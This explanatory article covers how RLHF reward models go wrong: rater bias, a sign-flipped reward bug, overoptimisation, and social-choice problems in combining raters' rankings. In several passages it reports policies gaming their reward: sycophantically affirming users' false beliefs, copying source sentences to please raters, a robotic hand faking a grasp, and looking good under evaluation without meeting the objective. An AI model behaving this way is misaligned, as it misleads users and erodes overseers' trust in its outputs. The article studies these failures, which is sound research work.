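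They also tested several realistic biases. In small grid worlds where a move went in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time, simulated people underestimated that risk or cared too much about immediate rewards. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, ten real people often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching landing pads off to one side. The researchers had the learner infer the pad's position, starting with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually moving towards a model of the actual players. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the position.

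These findings are reassuring about ordinary biases, but the rewards in the experiments depended on a single unknown number, such as the position of the pad. A reward model has to learn far more than that. The analysis also assumes that, under the correct model of the person, no other reward fits their behaviour as well as the true one, so it doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If that assumption holds, a learner whose model of people is nearly right will infer nearly the right values, but behaviour alone cannot show that the model is nearly right.

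### Raters who prefer the worse response

Suppose one response to a factual question confidently states a falsehood, while the other gives the truth with some hedging. If raters pick the falsehood 60 percent of the time, the best-fitting gap between the truth's score and the falsehood's is

ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41

As with a jury whose members are each wrong more often than right, more data only confirms the mistake.

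Training can then turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. If the starting model produces the two responses equally often, a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1 produces the false one 98 percent of the time.

Sycophancy is a well-studied case of this. A sycophantic language model tends to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the problem from raters to the trained policy. It cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who analyzed human preference data and found that raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake.

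The effect on scores depends on how strong these preferences are as well as how common they are. For each pair in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, the rate at which raters choose agreement can be converted into log-odds in favour of agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, agreeing responses get a higher average score than corrections exactly when the average of these log-odds across all such pairs is positive.

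A reward model can score corrections higher than agreement on average even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters compare agreeing responses with corrections, and in nine-tenths of the pairs they choose agreement 60 percent of the time. In the other tenth, agreeing would be absurd, and they choose the correction 99 percent of the time. If the reward gap in each pair equals the log-odds of choosing agreement, the average gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

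Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions from factual benchmarks. They added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts and the corrections did on the rest, so the inversion was partial. These figures may not match how often the inversion occurs with responses that a model gives without such instructions.

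The score gaps predicted what happened under optimisation. The team split the prompts into those where endorsements scored higher and those where corrections did, then applied best-of-N sampling to each group. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic after that training than before it.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which they acknowledge is difficult because a response can endorse a view through framing alone. It also requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. The penalty is sensible when a developer knows this, but the developer can't learn it from raters' choices if the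 raters hold the same false beliefs.

Other rater errors could pass through training in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines biases that come from the rater's state rather than from the content of prompts and responses. Such a bias reverses the ranking of a pair only if it makes raters choose the better response less than half the time.

Raters can also reward a shortcut because it makes their work easier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human judgements for each task. Three raters then compared its summaries with human-written ones for each of 1,024 texts. The majority preferred the model's summary for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles.

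When the researchers examined the summaries, they found that the model was mostly copying. In the Reddit summaries, 71 percent of its sentences came straight from the post, and in the news summaries 98 percent came from the article. A program that copied the first three sentences did even better than the model against the human-written summaries, winning 97 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 89 percent on news articles. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences, which is a quick way to make sure that a summary is accurate.

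The raters were partly right, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The model trained on the raters' preferences produced 26 accurate summaries for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But accuracy is only one part of a good summary, and the researchers concluded that their raters had been judging something other than the overall quality they wanted.

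A policy can also learn to exploit what raters fail to see. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Raters who judged by appearance would rank a convincing imitation above a real attempt that failed. Such errors reverse the order of pairs in which the worse behavior looks better, but they don't invert the whole ranking, because a hand that really grasps the ball also looks better than one that moves at random.

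### A reversed sign

A programming error can cause a full inversion even when the raters and the reward model are both right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how this happened to the OpenAI team in 2019, when they were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. The team had told raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful.

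During a reorganisation of the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normal training maximises the score minus a KL penalty, which keeps the text close to natural language. Reversing that whole expression would have turned the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text, and the model would probably have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so it still worked as a penalty:

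maximise: −(average score) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The policy therefore moved towards the lowest-scoring text that still read like ordinary English. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out when training had finished. They later suggested giving raters something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which a worker can pull to stop the production line.

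Training followed the exact reverse of the reward model's ranking. If ordinary training would triple the odds of response A relative to response B, training with the reversed reward triples the odds of B relative to A. A good reward model makes the result worse. Reversing random scores would have made little difference, but these scores reliably identified the text that raters liked least.

Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" throughout a dataset would have the same effect, because training would then fit the reversed scores. A mistake that swaps only some of the labels is less predictable. If it swaps 30 percent of them at random, a preference of 75 percent appears in the data as

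0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60

The gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.41, but the order stays the same. If the same 30 percent instead consists of all the comparisons about safety, the reward model will learn to prefer unsafe responses while ranking most other pairs correctly. The full reversal at OpenAI was obvious to anyone who read a few outputs, but a reversal confined to safety could go unnoticed until someone tried prompts about safety.

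### When training seeks out the exceptions

A ranking can also be right about typical responses and wrong about extreme ones. This matters because training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which may be unlike anything raters compared. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three responses. The starting model produces each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the third 2 percent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature.

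Suppose that this feature has a value of 0 for the first two responses and 1 for the third. The learned scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. They put the first response above the second, which is correct, but they put the worst response on top. In a sample of pairs from the starting model, leaving out pairs of identical responses, the learned order would be right 92 percent of the time. The table gives the results of training with weaker and weaker KL penalties:

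| Penalty strength β | First response | Second response | Third response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Quality improves at first, because the policy gives the first response more often and the second less often. It then falls as the policy shifts to the third response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that the learned score looks useful on the starting model's output, but strong optimisation still concentrates on a rare response that scores well mainly for the wrong reason. Optimising a fully inverted ranking would also lead to the worst response, but quality would fall from the start.

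Low average error doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the true quality lost by following the learned scores instead of the true ones. Suppose a reward model correctly scores every response at 0, except for a terrible one that it scores at 1.4. If the starting model produces the terrible response once in a million times, the average error is negligible. With β = 0.1, however, the ideal trained policy multiplies the odds of that response by exp(14), or about 1.2 million, and produces it more than half the time. A real training run might avoid this harm because it never samples the response, but not because the average error is low.

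Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising.

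Two formulas fitted the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, then

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The researchers chose it using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

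Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a fall in the gold score must come from mistakes in that order. If higher-ranked responses were always at least as good on average, drawing more responses could not lower the winner's average quality.

Random noise in the scores does not explain the fall in true score either. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal spread, each extra point of learned score brings half a point of true score on average. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the learned score, but it does not fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame failures outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary responses, so a reward model learns to favour length. Past some point, extra length stops helping, but the model keeps rewarding it.

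Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. The size of the policy made little difference to where the gold score peaked, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold model always labelled pairs according to its own scores, so the fall in gold score did not depend on rater error. The researchers acknowledge that human raters' mistakes would be a further problem. The experiments used GPT-3-era models and an artificial standard of truth, so the exact curves may not carry over to current systems.

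Later work has found the same rise and fall in true quality elsewhere, but also exceptions. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues found it in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods that select among finished responses, such as best-of-N. In these methods, true quality can rise throughout even with an imperfect reward model, or it can rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the model's errors lie.

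Optimisation can also reverse a rater bias. Suppose all responses that correct a user's mistake score 1. Of the responses that endorse it, 99 percent score 0 and the other 1 percent, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections score much higher on average. If the starting model endorses the mistake half the time, training with β = 1 lowers that to 30 percent. With heavier training, at β = 0.2, the few charming endorsements dominate, and the policy endorses the mistake more than 99 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, so a developer who tests for sycophancy after light training cannot assume the result will hold after heavier training.

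In all these cases the inversion is partial, since the reward model still ranks most ordinary pairs correctly. But the policy can behave almost as badly as it would under a full inversion, because it ends up giving mostly responses that the reward model misranks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* observes that the policy more often learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective, and that the failure rarely looks like a total collapse.

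A common precaution is to pause training periodically, collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses, and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k, if a and b stay the same in every round. New comparisons can correct a reward model that has had to extrapolate, but they do not help if the raters prefer the worse response. OpenAI's summarisation team collected new comparisons throughout training, and their model still learned to copy.

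## Combining the rankings of people who disagree

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Suppose again that a user asks whether to send a short story to a magazine. Response A says the ending does not work, B praises the story throughout, and C declines to give an opinion. One rater thinks that criticism is the most useful reply and that any opinion is better than none, so she ranks them A, B, C. Another cares most about the writer's confidence and ranks them B, C, A. A third thinks that an AI system should not judge fiction, but that if it does it should be honest, and ranks them C, A, B. All three orderings are complete and transitive, and a reward model has to combine them into a single ordering.

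### Cycles among raters

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds share requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the scores would have to satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln 2

r(B) − r(C) = ln 2

r(C) − r(A) = ln 2

The left-hand sides add up to 0 because each score is added once and subtracted once. The right-hand sides add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these shares to show that no set of scores can fit such raters. A reward model comes closest by giving all three responses the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one.

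How often cycles arise depends on how much raters differ and how many responses they compare. According to Dong and colleagues, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of raters grows. The number of responses must matter too, because extra raters alone don't make a cycle likely among three responses. In the simplest model, where every rater is equally likely to hold any ranking, three responses form a majority cycle 5.6 percent of the time with three raters and about 8.8 percent of the time with a very large number. But 100 responses contain 33 separate groups of three, and with many raters the chance that none of those groups forms a cycle is 0.912³³, or about 5 percent.

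In this model of random rankings, majority preferences among 100 responses almost certainly contain a cycle, but that need not do much damage, because about 90 percent of groups of three responses still have a consistent majority order. Real raters also agree more often than the model assumes. The InstructGPT raters agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons, while two random rankings agree on half of all pairs on average.

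### Training as an election

A reward model can disagree with the majority even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against all the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

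The result follows from the loss. Raising A's score raises the share of wins that the model predicts for A against every other response. The loss is lowest when, for each response, the predicted shares add up to the same total as the actual shares:

sum of predicted win shares = sum of actual win shares

A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so it must have a higher actual total, which is what Borda count measures.

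Suppose that three raters rank the story responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each response to each of the others:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B and rank A first overall. But B wins more pairwise comparisons in total, so the reward model ranks B first. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, but only 40 percent do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case in which three of five people name blue as their favourite colour, but red scores seven points to blue's six.

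B wins because nobody ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this feature of Borda count may partly explain why some trained models feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, but developers also train models directly to be cautious, so the two causes would be hard to separate.

The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. If the developer never pairs B with C, the only information is that A beats each of them 60 percent of the time, so A comes first. The same five raters can therefore produce either winner without changing their opinions, depending on which pairs the developer shows them.

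The result also depends on which responses are compared. Without C, A would have beaten B by three votes to two. Both groups rank C directly below B, as they would a slightly clumsier version of B, and beating C raises B's average share of wins. With nine such versions instead of one, that share would rise from 0.7 to 0.94, while A's would stay at 0.6. This is a realistic possibility, because a language model that tends to praise will generate many versions of B. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots from votes have a similar weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that strategically choosing which models to enter could lift a model by up to 15 places under Borda count, and by up to 8 under a variant that gives less weight to lower positions.

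Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the three who favour A falsely place B last. A's total stays at 1.2, C's rises to 1.0 and B's falls to 0.8. A now wins, as they wanted, but the reward model ranks C above B, although all five raters really prefer B to C. Paid contractors may not care enough to do this, but users who want to change how a chatbot treats a political topic might.

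### Majorities and strength of preference

It would be too quick to conclude that the majority's choice was right and the reward model's wrong. If some people care far more than others, the majority's choice may do less good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs each of these users 1 unit of benefit, that they make up 80 percent of the total, and that each of the others gains 50. The average effect is

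0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 50 = 9.2

Mentioning the grant is therefore much better on average, but leaving it out wins 80 percent of the comparisons between the two. A chatbot trained with a reward model based on those comparisons would learn to leave it out.

The researchers prove that Borda count gives the same order as average benefit if each person's departure from the average is random and follows the same distribution for every response, with some mild conditions on the distribution's shape. The Pell Grant case violates the same-distribution condition because people differ over that information much more than over most other advice. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

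The ranking in the worked case could be wrong by both standards at once. If the three raters who favour A benefit greatly from it and the other two barely care, A is both the best option on average and the majority's choice, but training still puts B first. But ignoring how strongly people feel has advantages. The researchers note that a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

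### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Changing the voting rule would not remove every fault. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y.
- Its order for X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
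- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Bradley-Terry training violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Adding C changed the order of A and B, although nobody changed their mind about those two. Training satisfies the other three conditions if the reward model can give each response any score and the data cover every pair equally.

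Independence may be the right condition to give up. If someone ranks B, C, A, the option between B and A could be a sign that they think B is much better than A. A ranking of A, B, C has no such sign that A is much better than B. Borda count uses this difference as rough evidence of strength of preference, but the evidence depends on which options are ranked. If C is nearly a copy of B, its position between B and A is almost no evidence of how far apart B and A are.

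Dai and Fleisig (2024) caution in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that differences between elections and RLHF may affect how such theorems apply. One large difference is that voters rank all the candidates, whereas a reward model has to score unseen responses from the features they share with other responses. As a result, the reward model can also violate the condition about unanimous preferences.

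### Overruling everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Most reward models end in a layer of this kind, although training usually adjusts the features too. The paper tests training methods against two conditions. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the reward model ranks the preferred response higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking the reward model can express agrees with the majority on every pair, training produces that ranking. Bradley-Terry training fails both tests, as does training with a wide range of similar losses.

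A small version of their counterexample shows how. Suppose the features are detail and candour. Two-thirds of raters like both equally, so their score for a response is detail plus candour. The other third ignore candour and want as little detail as possible. They compare every pair of these four responses:

| Response | Detail | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.001 | 0.0015 |

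S is almost identical to R but has slightly less detail and slightly more candour, and every rater slightly prefers it. For the larger group, the extra candour outweighs the lost detail, while the smaller group prefers less detail. Training produces weights of about 0.35 for detail and 0.17 for candour. Relative to R, S loses 0.00035 for detail and gains only 0.00026 for candour, so the reward model ranks S below R even though every rater prefers S. The raters' disagreements about P, Q and R determine the weights almost entirely, because misranking such a tiny difference hardly affects the loss.

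A difference this small would not matter in itself, but the weights that cause the misranking apply to every response. A response that gave up a thousand times as much detail relative to R, and gained a thousand times as much candour, would also rank below R if raters never compared it.

Ge and colleagues offer a different rule that passes both tests. It counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the most wins among those that some set of weights could put there. It excludes any ranking that reverses a unanimous preference. The rule applies to a fixed list of responses, for which a developer knows or can estimate which response in each pair a majority prefers. The researchers stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods.

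*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) argues that violations of Pareto optimality matter more when the "voters" are a few principles than when they are thousands of raters, who are rarely unanimous. Some developers ask which of two responses is more helpful, which is more honest and which is more harmless, then train on all the answers. A reward model that violates Pareto optimality could score a response higher even though it is less helpful and more toxic, which no weighting of helpfulness against harmlessness could justify.

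They show that the same failure can occur with more flexible reward models, including those where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features or is computed by a small neural network with one hidden layer. Changing the data works better. Training a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction in the space of features, because moving the weights towards something all voters want then lowers the loss for every voter. Equal coverage of directions is not enough if the lengths vary.

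Rescaling the differences to equal length is straightforward, but it is harder to cover every direction evenly. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions, or collecting more of them, but they have not proved that a practical amount of reweighting or additional data would be enough.

Even ideal data does not guarantee majority consistency, though they doubt this is a fault. If 51 percent of voters favour one set of weights and 49 percent another, majority consistency requires the reward model to adopt the first set entirely, and to switch entirely to the second if two voters in a hundred change sides. A compromise between the two sets may be better.

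### A more favourable result

According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison, as in most preference data. This doesn't conflict with the Borda result, which describes different data. With one label per pair, every recorded share is either 0 or 100 percent. If the labels contain no cycle, the top response has beaten all the others, the next has beaten all but the top one, and so on, so Borda count and the recorded majorities give the same order.

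But one rater's choice now counts as the majority on each pair. If a developer draws one of the five raters at random for each pair of story responses, the labels match the true majority on all three pairs only 36 percent of the time. They put B first 40 percent of the time and form a cycle the other 24 percent. A reward model also pools labels from similar pairs, so over a large dataset it learns something closer to the share of raters who prefer each response, and its ranking can again conflict with the majority's choices.

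The results on what training guarantees fit together once their assumptions are side by side:

| Scores and data | Unanimous preferences | Majority order |
|---|---|---|
| Any scores; many raters on every pair (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Respected | Can fail |
| Weighted sum of fixed features; many raters on every pair (Ge and colleagues) | Can fail | Can fail |
| Weighted sum; differences of equal length in every direction (Hollender and Kraiczy) | Respected | Can fail |
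| Any scores; one rater per pair, no cycles (Xiao and colleagues) | Respected | Respected, as recorded |

### Disagreement that a reward model cannot see

The amount of disagreement a reward model faces depends partly on which responses it can distinguish. The model turns each pair of prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and computes a score from that list. Two responses with the same representation must therefore get the same score.

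Dong and colleagues use this to split the loss. The *excess loss* is the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows the share of raters on every pair. They prove that

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost from forcing what remains into a single set of scores.

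The three raters whose preferences form a cycle illustrate both parts. A reward model that can distinguish all three responses has no embedding loss. It does best by giving them equal scores, which leaves a loss of about 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. If the representation cannot tell A from C, the agreement cost falls to zero. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B and one-third prefer C to B, so on average the merged response beats B half the time, which equal scores fit perfectly. But the reward model still predicts an even split on pairs where raters divide two to one, so the embedding loss is 0.057. The raters' preferences still form a cycle, but the reward model can no longer detect it because it treats candid criticism and silence as the same reply.

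The team measured both parts on three public datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). On all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though the team says only that this may be the case for MT-Bench.

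The rise in agreement cost is good evidence that finer distinctions expose more disagreement, but weaker evidence that developers should prefer coarser representations. A finer representation that keeps all the old distinctions can still produce every set of scores the coarser one could, because it can give the same score to responses it can tell apart. The lowest achievable total excess loss therefore cannot rise. If the measured total rises, the cause is probably the way the scores were fitted or the limits placed on them. Training also may not find the best balance by itself. When the researchers updated the representation and the scores together for ten rounds on artificial data, the total excess loss went up.

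### Doing without a single ranking

If no single set of scores fits, a developer can use the kind of model proposed in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which takes two responses and predicts what share of raters prefer the first. Because the model never assigns scores, it can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984.

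When three raters' rankings form a cycle, Nash learning produces a policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each. With the three raters who rank A, B, C and the two who rank B, C, A, the policy always gives A, because a majority prefers A to B and to C. Adding copies of B would not change this. Nash learning therefore corrects two of Borda count's faults.

The policy also loses information that a ranking provides, because how often it gives a response does not measure how good the response is. Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. The policy then gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each, although most raters prefer B to C. For feedback on a story, choosing at random may be acceptable. In the sickroom, if raters' preferences formed a cycle between telling the truth, lying and refusing to answer, the assistant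 would choose at random whether to lie to a grieving father.

Minorities do no better under Nash learning when there are only two options. If 51 percent of raters prefer one response, the policy gives it every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making the policy reflect the size of the group that holds each view. This treats groups more evenly, but a view held by a tenth of raters would then shape some of the answers, even if it were cruel or false.

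Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of people. The college-admissions chatbot could then tell only low-income students about the Pell Grant. This works well when an answer affects only the person who asked for it and the system knows which group that person belongs to. It is less suitable when the answer affects others, such as a message meant to humiliate a colleague.

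Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies a theorem of Amartya Sen's about the limits of combining preferences. If a rule for combining preferences works for any set of preferences and never overrides a unanimous one, at most one person can have the final say over even a single pair of options. The theorem relies on people having preferences about each other's private affairs. For example, if two users each care more about what the other's assistant says than about what their own says, letting each control their own assistant can produce a result that both like less than some alternative.

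When the groups have to share one policy, the developer still needs a rule for combining their scores. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the lowest group's score. But comparisons don't determine the zero point or scale of each group's scores, so they cannot establish which group is worst off. The developer has to decide how to put the groups on a common scale, and that decision can determine who benefits.

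All of this requires knowing which group produced each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to do without that information by predicting a range of possible scores for each response. They used a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, by counting how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

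| Training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the two kinds of judgement gave a ranking that neither group of raters had been asked for. Judging each response by the low end of its range nearly halved the failures, because a response that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range. Using the middle of the range gave a failure rate of 32.1 percent, so the benefit came from using the low end rather than from the range alone. Caution was right in this case because the researchers already knew that harmful answers were worse. The same caution would penalise candid criticism in the story responses simply because some raters dislike it.

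### Correct, or only fair?

Whether a combined ranking can be correct depends on why the raters disagree. Ge and colleagues distinguish people who make noisy estimates of a common truth from people who legitimately disagree because their values differ. The raters' choices may look the same in both cases.

If there is a correct ranking, the combined ranking is an estimate of it, and the best rule for combining rankings is the one that is most often right. Condorcet studied this problem in the 1780s, and the economist Peyton Young developed his answer two centuries later. Suppose one order of A, B and C is correct, all six orders are equally likely beforehand, and each vote on a pair is independently right with the same probability. The five raters voted three to two for A over B, three to two for A over C, and five to nothing for B over C. If each vote is right 80 percent of the time, there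 is a 76 percent chance that A is the best response. If each is right only 55 percent of the time, B is slightly more likely to be the best, with a 44 percent chance compared with 40 percent for A. A and B are equally likely to be the best when each vote is right about 59 percent of the time.

On these assumptions, Borda count is a reasonable way to find the best response when raters are unreliable, and following the majority is better when they are more accurate. A cycle means only that some votes were wrong. As with Condorcet's juries, this depends on raters doing better than chance and not sharing a bias.

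If the raters differ in their values and each is right about what they themselves prefer, there is no single correct order to estimate from their votes. A combined ranking can then only be a fair compromise. Borda count is arguably one, because it gives every rater the same influence, however strongly they feel. It scores each response by the share of other responses that a rater ranks below it, averaged across raters. People who care about protecting minorities could reasonably prefer a rule that favours the worst-off group, and people who care about total benefit could prefer one that counts how strongly raters feel.

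On one account, the correct ordering is the one that people would accept as the basis for a shared system. If they would all accept Borda count, then its result is correct because a fair procedure produced it. An election can have this kind of authority even over those who lost, but ordinary reward models probably don't. Few raters know that their choices feed into a Borda count, and the result can depend on which pairs the developer happened to show them and how many near-copies of a response the language model produced. Someone who lost because of such details would have little reason to accept the ranking.

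Real datasets mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Raters might split 60 to 40 over the correct dose of a medicine, and 60 to 40 over whether to tell a dying man that his son is dead. In both cases, a reward model learns a gap of about 0.41 between the two answers. For the dose, a developer should look for better-informed raters, and could ignore the minority if it turned out to be mistaken. For the dying man, better information might not change the split, and the developer would have to choose whose values to follow, or let the patient choose.

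## How reward models score when tested against reference orderings

Researchers test a reward model by comparing its scores with a reference ordering, the ordering they treat as right. The reference ordering may come from voters, a program that checks answers, or another language model. A good result shows that the reward model agrees with that source, which may itself be wrong.

### Three measures

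Most benchmarks report *pairwise accuracy*, the share of response pairs that the reward model's scores rank in the same order as the reference. Random guessing would get 50 percent on average.

*Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the right response above all the others in a group, usually of four. Guessing among four responses gets 25 percent. This measure is stricter than pairwise accuracy because one mistake fails the whole prompt. If mistakes were independent, a reward model with 70 percent pairwise accuracy would score the right response above all three wrong ones only 34 percent of the time (0.7³). Real results are usually better because the three comparisons share the same right response. When the reward model scores that response too low, it tends to get several comparisons wrong at once, so the same number of mistakes affects fewer prompts.

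*Ranking consistency* is the share of response groups that the reward model puts in the same order however the prompt is worded. A group of four responses has 24 possible orders, so random rankings would match across three wordings once in 576 times. This measure needs no reference ordering, but a good result does not show that the order is right, because a reward model that always ranked longer responses higher would also be perfectly consistent.

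### Where the reference orderings come from

*RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of the labels come from earlier comparisons of chatbots, which the RewardBench team checked by hand. Other labels follow from how the pair was made, such as when one response contains working code and the other a version with a bug.

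*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, takes its reference ordering from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots. On the harder prompts, the best reward model matched 66.6 percent of the votes. A baseline that favours longer responses matched 59.8 percent, slightly more than Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model. On a separate set of responses to questions with checkable answers, the same baseline did slightly worse than guessing. So the votes measure what people like, but a reward model can match many of them by learning to favour length.

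*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses new prompts from real chatbot users. In five of the benchmark's six parts, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The table shows how the team decided which responses were right, and the scores of the reward model with the highest average, an 8-billion-parameter model built by Skywork.

| Part | What settled the right answer | Score of the top model |
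|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agreed on which responses were accurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | A program checked rules such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | A majority vote among generated answers, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | A language model applied written criteria, then people checked | 96.7% |
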